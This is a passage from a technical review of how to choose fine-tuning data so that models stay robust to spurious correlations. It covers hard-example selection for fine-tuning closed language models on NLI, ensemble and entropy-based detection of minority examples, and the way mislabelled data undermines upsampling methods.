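The methods described so far change how a network trains, by weighting its loss, altering its targets or retraining its last layer. Customers who fine-tune a large language model through the provider's service usually cannot make these changes. They upload a file of training examples and get a model back, so their main choice is what to put in the file.

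In 2025, a group of researchers tested whether harder examples make a better file. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R, which are all several generations old by now, on 10,000 SNLI pairs each. They then tested the models on SNLI and eleven other NLI datasets, which they called challenging if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent. The six challenging sets are:

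- the three rounds of ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model
- WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model wrote together
- COPA-NLI, which asks whether one event is a more likely cause or effect than another
- a set of entailments that a premise implies without stating them

The five easier sets are MNLI-matched, MNLI-mismatched, the fact-checking set FEVER, the science set SciTail, and a set of more explicit hypotheses from the same source as the implied ones.

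### Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on the challenging sets

| Model | SNLI test | Six challenging sets | Five easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted only | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted only | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Command R, fine-tuned | 91.14 | 59.48 | 82.51 |

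Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini raised its accuracy on SNLI by more than seven points but lowered its average on the challenging sets by five. Gemini gained ten points on SNLI and lost eleven on the challenging sets. More data of the same kind did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.71 percent on the challenging sets after training on 5,000 pairs and 59.57 percent after training on 20,000.

The drop probably overstates how much ability the models lost. The prompted versions saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step before answering, while the fine-tuned versions had learned to give the label directly, so the comparison changes the prompting as well as the training. Fine-tuning on SNLI also teaches the models SNLI's standard for entailment. Gemini's largest drop, from 85.10 to 58.82 percent, was on the implied entailments. In one of these, neighbours whisper about a woman who throws litter onto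 her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike her neglect of the property. Someone following SNLI's instructions might well label that neutral.

Shortcuts probably cause some of the loss. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models often reach high accuracy on familiar data by exploiting spurious patterns. Its remedy, which needs no flagged examples, splits the change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights into components ordered by size and keeps only the largest. This reduced the effect of the shortcut for every model and dataset tested, by up to a factor of five on CivilComments, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The shortcut was therefore concentrated in the smaller components in these experiments.

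### What this means for results on encoders

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are *encoders*, which turn a whole text into a representation that a classifier can use. GPT-4o-mini and the other two are autoregressive models, which generate text one piece at a time. The researchers also trained encoders on all 550,000 SNLI pairs. DeBERTa-large averaged 48.42 percent on the challenging sets, more than 17 points below Gemini, which was fine-tuned on less than 2 percent of that data. The two kinds of model did about equally well on SNLI itself, so this difference is not visible in SNLI scores.

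The gap is much larger than most of the gains from rebalancing methods on encoders. With Stacey and Rei's generated text and an ensemble, a DeBERTa model trained on SNLI reached 85.77 percent on MNLI-matched. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.93 percent on the same test after ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who can use any model will therefore probably gain more from choosing a better one than from upsampling. The researchers conclude that small encoders are no longer suitable baselines for measuring robustness.

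That conclusion is reasonable for claims about the best available robustness, but the encoder results are still useful because people still distil small models to save money, and DMU was designed for those models. The more serious concern is that gains on weak models may not carry over to strong ones. DMU's gain on SNLI-hard was about six points when the student was TinyBERT, but less than half a point when it was BERT.

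Some of the test sets may also have been in the language models' pretraining data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) looked for effects of such exposure in eight language models, using damaged inputs such as sentences with their nouns removed. It found no link between a model's exposure to a benchmark and its robustness to the damage. But with the nouns removed, all eight models were more robust on items that imitate MNLI than on items that lack its cues. Language models' high scores on MNLI may therefore still depend partly on shortcuts, which is a reason to give more weight to the challenging sets.

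### Replacing part of the data with harder examples

To choose harder examples, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 random SNLI pairs. They then selected 500 new pairs per label from the rest of SNLI, removed as many old ones at random, and fine-tuned again. The file stayed the same size, with 15 percent of its contents replaced. They compared four ways of getting the new pairs:

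- *misclassified*: pairs that the model gets wrong
- *difficulty score*: pairs that the model, before fine-tuning, rates as difficult
- *joined hypotheses*: pairs made harder by joining hypotheses together
- *uncertainty*: pairs for which the fine-tuned model's prediction has the highest entropy

The GPT-4o-mini results are averages over five random seeds. For the last column, one of the researchers read 50 examples per method and judged whether the labels were right.

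| New examples | Challenging sets | Easier sets | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.62 | 79.63 | 4% |
| random | 59.51 | 79.16 | – |
| misclassified | 59.39 | 78.62 | 54% |
| difficulty score | 60.46 | 79.92 | 16% |
| joined hypotheses | 60.77 | 78.93 | – |
| uncertainty | 61.07 | 80.28 | 24% |

Selecting examples by uncertainty gave the largest gain on the challenging sets, 1.45 points, while selecting the model's errors did not help. None of the gains was statistically significant with five seeds, so the researchers repeated the uncertainty test with 20. Selecting by uncertainty then raised the average from 59.57 to 60.51 percent, a smaller but significant gain. On the easier sets the difference was only 0.11 points.

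About four fifths of this average gain comes from COPA-NLI, where accuracy in the 20-seed test rose by 4.4 points, from 56.5 to 60.9 percent. The set has two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50 percent. Across the three rounds of ANLI, the mean gain was only about 0.4 points.

The results are better for models trained on MNLI. Uncertainty again added about 1.4 points on the challenging sets, but this time scores rose by about two points on every round of ANLI and didn't change on COPA-NLI. This is some evidence that harder training data can help on adversarial examples.

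Replacing more of the data did not increase the benefit. With 30 percent of the SNLI pairs replaced, average accuracy on the challenging sets was 59.41 percent, slightly below the baseline, and with 45 percent replaced it was 60.21 percent. Accuracy on the easier sets rose steadily, to 81.31 percent. The researchers suspect that hard examples become over-represented, but with five seeds the variation could also be noise.

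Selection produced a 20-seed gain of 0.94 points, less than a fifth of the 5.13 points that GPT-4o-mini lost through fine-tuning. A customer who cares mostly about challenging inputs would have done better to prompt the model without fine-tuning it.

The experiment also differs from ensemble upsampling in that a single model selected the examples and the examples were new, whereas JTT and DMU repeat examples already in the training set. New examples add information that copies cannot, though the random replacements show that novelty alone did not help. An advantage of the design is that the detector judged pairs it had not trained on, so it could not have memorised their labels during fine-tuning.

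### Wrong labels among the hard examples

Wrong labels may explain why selecting errors failed. If the 50 misclassified pairs checked by hand are typical, about 810 of the 1,500 selected had wrong labels, which would raise the share of wrong labels in the whole file from 4 to about 11.5 percent. Selecting by uncertainty would raise it to only 7 percent. The samples are small and NLI labels are partly a matter of opinion, but the difference between 27 wrong labels in the misclassified sample and 12 in the uncertain one is unlikely to be chance.

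A model as good as GPT-4o-mini tends to disagree with the label of an SNLI pair either because the pair is difficult or because the label is wrong. When the label is wrong, the model is often confident in its answer. Selecting examples by errors includes such pairs, while selecting by entropy leaves them out, because entropy is low when the model is confident. The two selections shared about a third of their examples.

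This fits the evidence that strong teacher models are poor detectors. The any-error rule would have the same problem with eight strong language models. DMU's loss rule gives some protection, but when a customer uploads a file of labelled pairs, any wrong labels in it go straight to the model.

Restricting the selection to uncertain pairs that the model had classified correctly did not work either. The average on the challenging sets fell to 59.51 percent, level with random replacement. So the useful examples seem to include some that the model really got wrong, mixed in with examples that were mislabelled.

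### Writing harder examples instead of finding them

The researchers also replaced part of the training data with premise-hypothesis pairs written by a language model. Short, simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the easier sets from 79.63 to 83.29 percent but lowered it on the challenging sets by 0.8 points. When the researchers prompted for longer premises and subtler hypotheses, then discarded pairs with doubtful labels, both averages rose, to 60.87 percent on the challenging sets and 82.24 percent on the easier ones.

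With these complex pairs, Gemini's average on the challenging sets rose from 65.90 to 68.72 percent, while Command R's fell from 59.48 to 58.24 percent. The uncertainty method requires probabilities, which Gemini and Command R did not supply, so the evidence for it comes from a single language model.

### When hard data hurts

Results on other tasks are another reason for caution. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They ranked the training examples by five measures of difficulty and kept only the hardest, in amounts ranging from 1 to 75 percent of the data. Selecting examples at random was consistently competitive and often worked best.

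They attribute this to *coverage*. To measure it, they grouped the training examples into clusters with similar representations and compared each cluster's share of the full data with its share of the selected data. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of this correlation may reflect the size of the selection, because smaller selections tend to match the full data less well and also to train worse models. But a method that ignores difficulty and takes one example from each cluster did at least as well as random selection on these tasks.

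The finding is evidence against training on hard examples alone, but weaker evidence against upsampling, which keeps every other example in the training set. Uncertainty selection is closer to upsampling in this respect, because 85 percent of the examples in its training file were chosen at random.

Using many models to measure difficulty doesn't avoid the problem. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the right and wrong answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks. They estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta_i$ for each question from the formula

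$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

If every model answers every question, ranking questions by $\beta_i$ gives the same order as ranking them by how many models get them wrong. The study's difficulty ranking therefore resembles one from an ensemble of thousands of models. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training on hard questions did not reliably help on easy ones, or vice versa. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels, and accuracy at distant levels was sometimes lower than before fine-tuning.

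*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Easy training data may resemble the test data too little, but hard data may force larger changes to the model. The cost of those changes grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{pre}})}{n}}$$

where the numerator measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state and $n$ is the number of training examples. Hard data should therefore do more good when there is plenty of it, or when the model is strong enough to fit it without changing much.

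Even a small share of hard examples can reduce a model's accuracy. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) compared training sets with and without hard examples, using a model that handles both images and text. When hard examples made up 5 percent of the data, accuracy fell by 3.74 percent on ImageNet-R and 2.51 percent on ImageNet-A, two sets of unusual images. The hard examples produced much larger gradients throughout training, so they had more influence than their number suggests, and upsampling them would increase that influence.

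### Selection by several language models

The closest published counterpart to an ensemble detector for language models is *CrowdSelect*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025). They used a public collection of instructions with answers from 19 language models and quality scores from three reward models, which are trained to rate answers. An instruction's *separability* is the variance of its scores across the answering models, a graded form of disagreement. Its *difficulty* is high when its average score is low. The researchers selected 1,000 instructions at a time and fine-tuned four small models on the best-rated answer to each.

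Choosing the instructions with the highest separability beat random choice for all four models, by an average of about 0.5 points on MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, and 4.5 points on Arena-Hard, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model. Li and colleagues also tried the opposite choices on one of the models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama:

| Instructions chosen | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
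|---|---|---|
| at random | 4.41 | 75.3 |
| highest separability | 5.06 | 83.3 |
| lowest separability | 4.73 | 81.8 |
| highest difficulty | 4.74 | 76.8 |
| lowest difficulty | 4.51 | 78.6 |

Fine-tuning on the instructions where the 19 models differed least also beat fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones, by 6.5 points on Arena-Hard. The instructions where the models differed most gave an 8-point gain, so disagreement can explain only a small part of it, and the 1.5-point difference is within the margin of error. On MT-Bench, disagreement explains about half of the gain.

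Covering the range of instructions also matters. For another version of Llama, Li and colleagues divided the instructions into 30 clusters and drew equally from each. Training on instructions chosen at random within each cluster gave scores of 6.72 on MT-Bench and 83.2 on Arena-Hard, while choosing them by separability gave 6.73 and 83.3. With 20 clusters, separability was 2.4 points ahead of random choice on Arena-Hard and level with it on MT-Bench. None of these tests measures reliance on shortcuts.

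Several language models can also help create the labels. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), small models label each example by majority vote, and hard examples go into a separate pool. When the pool is large enough, a person or a stronger language model labels it, and the small models train on the result. This order helps with wrong labels because the hard examples get better labels before the small models train on them.

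There is also some evidence that disagreement between models helps identify hard examples. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested three models from different companies on 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority vote was right. Models from different companies also gave more varied answers than models from the same company. However, the study aimed to decide where experts should spend their time, and it did not fine-tune a model on the selected cases.

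The probability one model assigns to another's answer is a signal that takes less compute to obtain. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses low probabilities to catch confident errors, which a model cannot detect from its own probabilities, and suggests using them to find hard training examples. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) needs only one model. It samples several answers to each instruction and favors instructions whose answers vary widely, but the answers would not vary if the model made the same mistake every time.

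Disagreement can also be a reason to give an example *less* weight. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, have a language model paraphrase each training example and measure how much a teacher's predictions differ between the versions. If the average difference is $D_i$, the example's weight in distillation is

$$w_i = e^{-D_i/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strict the method is. An example with identical predictions has a weight of 1, and one with $D_i = \tau$ has a weight of 0.37. For models trained on MNLI and tested on other NLI data, including HANS and SNLI, this beat standard distillation by 4.34 points on average. Some of that gain may come from training on the paraphrases, which standard distillation does not use.

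DMU gives extra weight to examples that the student gets wrong, while Kannangara and Dutta's method reduces the weight of examples on which the teacher is inconsistent. The two methods conflict less than they seem to, because both would give heavy weight to an example that a small student gets wrong and a teacher answers the same way in every paraphrase. But neither method guarantees that a consistent teacher is right, since a teacher can rely on the same shortcut in every paraphrase.

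There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses disagreement among several language models to select or weight fine-tuning data and then tests the resulting model on adversarial or minority examples.

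## How can minority examples be told apart from mislabelled ones?

A detector may disagree with the label of the deserted-pool pair because a pattern misleads it, and with the label of the mislabelled couch pair because that label is wrong. The disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which has happened. The 2025 paper *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* similarly treats both minority and mislabelled examples as atypical inputs that a network can fit by memorising them.

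Wrong labels can also hide minority examples. If someone mislabels the deserted-pool pair as a contradiction, the pattern predicts the recorded label, so the detector makes no error.

### A case with 400 wrong labels

Take the earlier artificial training set of 10,000 examples, 500 of them in the minority, and suppose that 400 of the majority examples have a wrong label. Every detector errs on those 400. As before, each of the eight models independently gets 60 percent of the minority examples and 5 percent of the other majority examples wrong. The expected flagged sets are:

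| Flag an example if | Minority | Mislabelled | Other majority | Minority share | Mislabelled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the single model errs | 300 | 400 | 455 | 26% | 35% |
| at least 1 of 8 errs (any-error rule) | 500 | 400 | 3,063 | 13% | 10% |
| at least 2 of 8 err | 496 | 400 | 521 | 35% | 28% |
| at least 3 of 8 err | 475 | 400 | 53 | 51% | 43% |
| at least 5 of 8 err (majority rule) | 297 | 400 | 0 | 43% | 57% |
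| all 8 err | 8 | 400 | 0 | 2% | 98% |

An example is flagged when enough of the eight models disagree with its label. Raising the number required removes ordinary false alarms first and then minority examples, but never mislabelled ones. A cut-off of three models has a precision of 90 percent when all the labels are right, but 51 percent when some are wrong. With the majority rule and six copies of each flagged example, mislabelled examples grow from 4 to 18 percent of the training data, while minority examples reach only 15 percent.

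Graded weights can make this worse. Kim and colleagues give by far the highest weights to examples that every committee member gets wrong, so a mislabelled example in that group would count about 20 times as much as a typical minority example.

The case is extreme, because real detectors memorise some wrong labels and then predict them, so those examples no longer count as errors. But stopping a detector early, the usual way to keep it from memorising minority examples, also keeps it from memorising wrong labels.

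### What wrong labels do to error-based methods

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped training labels at random and compared JTT with their own method, entropy-based debiasing (END), which upsamples uncertain examples instead of errors. Worst-group accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
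|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

At 10 percent label noise, JTT was worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. At 30 percent, its average accuracy was 10.7 percent, far below the 50 percent that guessing would give. The final model had learned to predict the opposite class, presumably because copies of mislabelled examples outnumbered correctly labelled ones. Ordinary training lost less than six points on Waterbirds and almost nothing on CelebA, so most of JTT's drop in accuracy came from the upsampling.

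Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, plotted the scores that JTT, *Learning from Failure* and a related method gave to clean and mislabelled examples. In all three, the scores of clean minority examples overlapped with those of mislabelled majority examples. Prediction entropy instead grouped the examples by whether they fit the spurious pattern, whatever their labels.

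### Why entropy can separate them

Consider a detector that relies mainly on the background in Waterbirds:

| Image and recorded label | Probability of landbird | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbird on land, mislabelled as a waterbird | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| waterbird on land, detector unsure | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| waterbird on land, detector confident | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.10 |

On the mislabelled image, the bird and the background both indicate a landbird, so the detector is confident. On a minority image they conflict, so the detector may be less confident. In that case, the mislabelled image ranks first by loss and the minority image ranks first by entropy. But if the detector uses only the background, as in the last row, both images get the same scores. A detector should follow the spurious pattern as closely as possible if its errors are used to find minority examples, but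 it needs to be uncertain where the pattern is misleading if its entropy is used instead.

Oh and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with two labels. Among the examples with the highest entropy, wrong labels are no more common than in the whole training set, while among those with the highest loss they are more common. The proof does not carry over directly to neural networks, which can memorise wrong labels and be overconfident on minority examples. Their detector therefore minimises

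$$2(1-p) - H$$

up to a weight on the second term, where $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. The first term never exceeds 2, however wrong the label looks, and the second discourages overconfidence. They also average the predictions of several snapshots from one noisy training run, which amounts to a small ensemble. On Waterbirds with 30 percent noise, minority examples made up as much as 30 percent of the flagged set, compared with 5 percent of the training data.

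Ahn and Yun instead sort the training examples by loss after a short warm-up, then continue training the detector only on the low-loss group, which should consist mostly of clean majority examples. The detector gets little further training on minority examples, so its predictions for them should be uncertain. They then sample every example in proportion to the entropy of its prediction and train the final model with the generalised cross-entropy loss, which limits the influence of wrong labels.

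The table gives percent accuracy on their test sets. "Noise" is the share of training labels that they redrew at random from all the classes. Some redrawn labels are right by chance, so with ten classes, a noise rate of 10 percent means about 9 percent of all training labels are wrong.

| Dataset | Minority | Noise | Ordinary training | *Learning from Failure* | JTT | Ahn and Yun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
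| coloured digits | 1% | 10% | 39.2 | 29.9 | 63.2 | 91.8 |
| coloured digits | 5% | 50% | 70.1 | 58.0 | 77.2 | 94.6 |
| corrupted photographs | 1% | 10% | 25.4 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| corrupted photographs | 5% | 50% | 31.9 | 29.7 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
| BAR (actions) | – | 10% | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| BFFHQ (gender, with age as the spurious feature) | – | 10% | 71.4 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 75.2 |

The method did best in every row, but its lead ranged from less than one point to 29. JTT still helped on the coloured digits, so wrong labels do not always ruin an error-based method. The minority share rises with the noise, so these figures do not isolate the effect of noise. The special loss alone does not explain the gains, since without entropy sampling it scored only 19.5 percent in the first row.

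Ahn and Yun found that cleaning the labels first throws away minority examples. On data with nearly 5,000 wrong labels, existing cleaning methods removed almost all the wrong labels, but also many correctly labelled minority examples. When the researchers used the known groups to give minority examples 50 times the weight, the same methods could remove wrong labels without losing the minority examples.

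Both studies tested entropy on images, except for a drug-affinity task in Oh and colleagues' work. The evidence on NLI is the GPT-4o-mini experiment in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025). Hand checks found wrong labels in 24 percent of the uncertain pairs and 54 percent of the misclassified ones.

### Label-free scores can still depend on the labels

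A score computed without the label still depends on it if the model has trained on that label. For example, if a fully trained network has memorised a wrong label and an early version of the same network has not, the two will disagree on the example, and a disagreement score will flag it. SELF avoids this problem by comparing the models on held-out examples.

Kumar's blurring test has the same weakness, because it looks for answers that a network has memorised individually, and a memorised wrong label should be as fragile as a memorised minority example. On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, without added noise, rebalancing with the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when rebalancing with the true groups.

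### Training dynamics

*Dataset cartography* uses the whole course of training. For each example, it records the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the recorded label after each epoch $e$, then computes the mean and the spread over $E$ epochs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}$$

A high mean marks an example as easy to learn, and a low mean marks it as hard. A large spread means that the model's predictions for the example changed during training. A mislabelled example whose label the model never learns to predict has a low mean and a small spread, while a minority example that it learns late has a larger spread. This distinction fails if the model also memorises the wrong label late in training.

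Reif and Schwartz treated hard-to-learn examples, those with the lowest means, as running against a shortcut, but their results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed these examples from MNLI's training set, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on test examples of the same kind fell from 59.9 to 51.7 percent. When they instead removed the same number of examples whose label is unusual among similar inputs, accuracy on that kind fell further, from 71.9 to 50.5 percent. Training on hard-to-learn examples therefore seems to help the model less with others of their kind. One would expect this if many had wrong or doubtful labels, though they may also just be more varied. Selecting examples with unusual labels doesn't reliably exclude mislabelled ones either, because a wrong label will often be unusual among similar inputs.

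*Forgettable examples* are ones that a model gets right at some point in training and wrong later. This definition should exclude mislabelled examples whose labels the model never learns, but broadening it to include examples that the model never gets right would bring them back in. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh et al., 2019) used forgetting to collect minority examples and then fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT and XLNet on them. Robustness improved on three challenging test sets, and larger versions of the models also benefited.

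### Self-influence

An example's *self-influence* estimates how much the loss on it would rise if it were missing from the training set. With $\nabla\ell$ for the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, it is approximately

$$\nabla\ell^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell$$

Researchers commonly look for wrong labels by comparing each example's label with the prediction of a model trained without that example. If a dog photograph is labelled "cat", a model trained on the other photographs would probably predict "dog", because those photographs do not support the label "cat".

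Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, first used self-influence to find minority examples with poor results, mostly a precision below 25 percent. They attributed this to a difference between minority and mislabelled examples. A seagull in a desert still looks like a seagull, so other seagull pictures support its label, whereas nothing in a mislabelled picture supports the wrong label. They therefore computed self-influence after only five epochs and used the generalised cross-entropy loss, so that the model had learned little beyond the spurious pattern. Precision rose from 32 to 92 percent on coloured digits with 0.5 percent minority examples, but fell from 63 to 38 percent on corrupted photographs with the same share.

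They then repeated the selection with three starting points and kept only the images that all three runs selected. Precision on the corrupted photographs was:

| Minority share of the training data | One run | Two runs agree | Three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 32% | 46% |
| 1% | 25% | 53% | 68% |
| 5% | 76% | 92% | 97% |

At a minority share of 1 percent, requiring three runs to agree removed about 666 of 751 majority images but only 67 of 249 minority ones. This is good evidence that an ensemble helps against random false alarms. But Jung and colleagues added no wrong labels, and all three runs would tend to select the same mislabelled images, as with the 400. Their changes also keep the detector from using the features that distinguish a seagull in a desert from a mislabelled picture.

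The method did help on text with naturally occurring label errors. Fine-tuning a JTT model on the selected examples raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 70.2 to 73.6 percent, with almost no loss in average accuracy.

### Trusted examples and trusted models

All the signals so far come from the training data, whose labels may be wrong. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on validation images with correct labels and known groups. The method uses a network pretrained on general photographs to compare each training image labelled as a waterbird with validation images of waterbirds on land. It then gives each training image a score $f_i$ using optimal transport, which finds the way to match two sets of images with the smallest total distance between them. The score is high if putting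 more weight on that image would increase this distance. The training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the validation waterbirds, so it gets a high score and little weight.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
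| group DRO, with group labels in training | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| last layer retrained with weights based on loss | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| labels corrected from similar images | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Group DRO was not robust to wrong labels, even though it knew the groups. Correcting labels from similar images worked better, but failed when only the minority groups had wrong labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1 to 7.5 percent as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10 to 60 percent. Above 50 percent, most images similar to a minority image also have the wrong label, so the correction spreads the error. Jo and colleagues' method still scored 78.3 percent, but it needs a lot of trusted data with group labels, since the Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set.

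A strong model could help tell them apart without group labels. Weak detectors would flag examples, and a strong teacher would discard those whose recorded label differed from its own answer. A strong teacher is a poor detector because it gets many minority examples right, but here that accuracy would help it keep those examples and would tend to make it reject wrong labels. Suppose it agrees with 80 percent of the minority labels (about BERT's accuracy on SNLI-hard), 95 percent of the other correct labels and 10 percent of the wrong ones. With a cut-off of three detectors, this check would leave 380 minority examples, 50 other majority examples and 40 wrong labels. It would lose 95 minority examples but reduce the mislabelled share of the flagged set from 43 to 9 percent. The teacher should not have been trained on the suspect labels, since it may have memorised them.

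DMU's loss rule is a mild form of this veto, but Stacey and Rei did not test the rule separately. Stacey and colleagues came closer to testing a veto when they kept only the uncertain pairs that GPT-4o-mini had classified correctly, and the gain from uncertainty sampling disappeared. The same model both selected and vetoed the pairs, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a strong model checked examples flagged by weaker ones. No published experiment seems to have tried that combination.

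### When careful annotators differ

A veto assumes that each example has one correct label, which many NLI items lack. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier studies of this. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people label each of nearly 500 items and concluded that the disagreements could not be dismissed as noise. For ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and people still disagreed on most of them. Models were also less accurate on items with less human agreement, so a detector based on model errors will tend to flag those items.

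Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate this *human label variation* from mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one item, the premise was that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis was that it could be as much as 5 dollars. The annotators had given this item all three labels, but every label except "neutral" counted as an error.

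Of 878 different labels, 129 were errors. The average item still had 1.5 valid labels, so most of the disagreement was real. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses the same data with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. These differences matter because an annotator with a strict standard for entailment may give labels that look wrong to others but are consistent.

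The dataset also provides a partial test of a strong model as a veto. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error:

| Ranking based on | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| mean probability during training (cartography) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| labels from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
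| number of the four annotators who chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| judgments of the other three annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

GPT-4 did much better than cartography, but it also read the annotators' reasons, and the cartography model had only these 500 items to train on. More than half of GPT-4's top 100 were valid labels, nearly all from items with more than one valid answer, so a veto based on that ranking would have removed more valid labels than errors. These items are unusually contentious, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model might do better on ordinary training data. The best result, 50.4, came from counting the annotators who chose each label and breaking ties by cartography, so training dynamics may be more useful alongside a second source of evidence than alone.

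Upsampling can distort what a model learns from such items. For one ChaosNLI item, 72 of 100 people chose entailment, 25 neutral and 3 contradiction. Suppose a training set has many items like it, each with one label from one person. Ordinary training would lead a model to give entailment a probability of about 0.72. A detector that always answers "entailment" then flags only the items that happen to have one of the other labels. With six copies of each flagged item, the proportions become

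$$0.72 : 6(0.25) : 6(0.03) = 0.72 : 1.50 : 0.18$$

or 30 percent entailment, 62.5 percent neutral and 7.5 percent contradiction. The final model would learn to answer "neutral" where nearly three quarters of people say "entailment".

Entropy-based selection would flag these items too, since a good model is unsure of them. But it would flag them regardless of their label, so the copies would keep the label proportions at 72, 25 and 3. Soft targets also help. If a teacher's probabilities match the annotators' proportions, DMU trains the student towards 0.25 for neutral, and a neutral-labelled item stops contributing to the loss once the student reaches that value.
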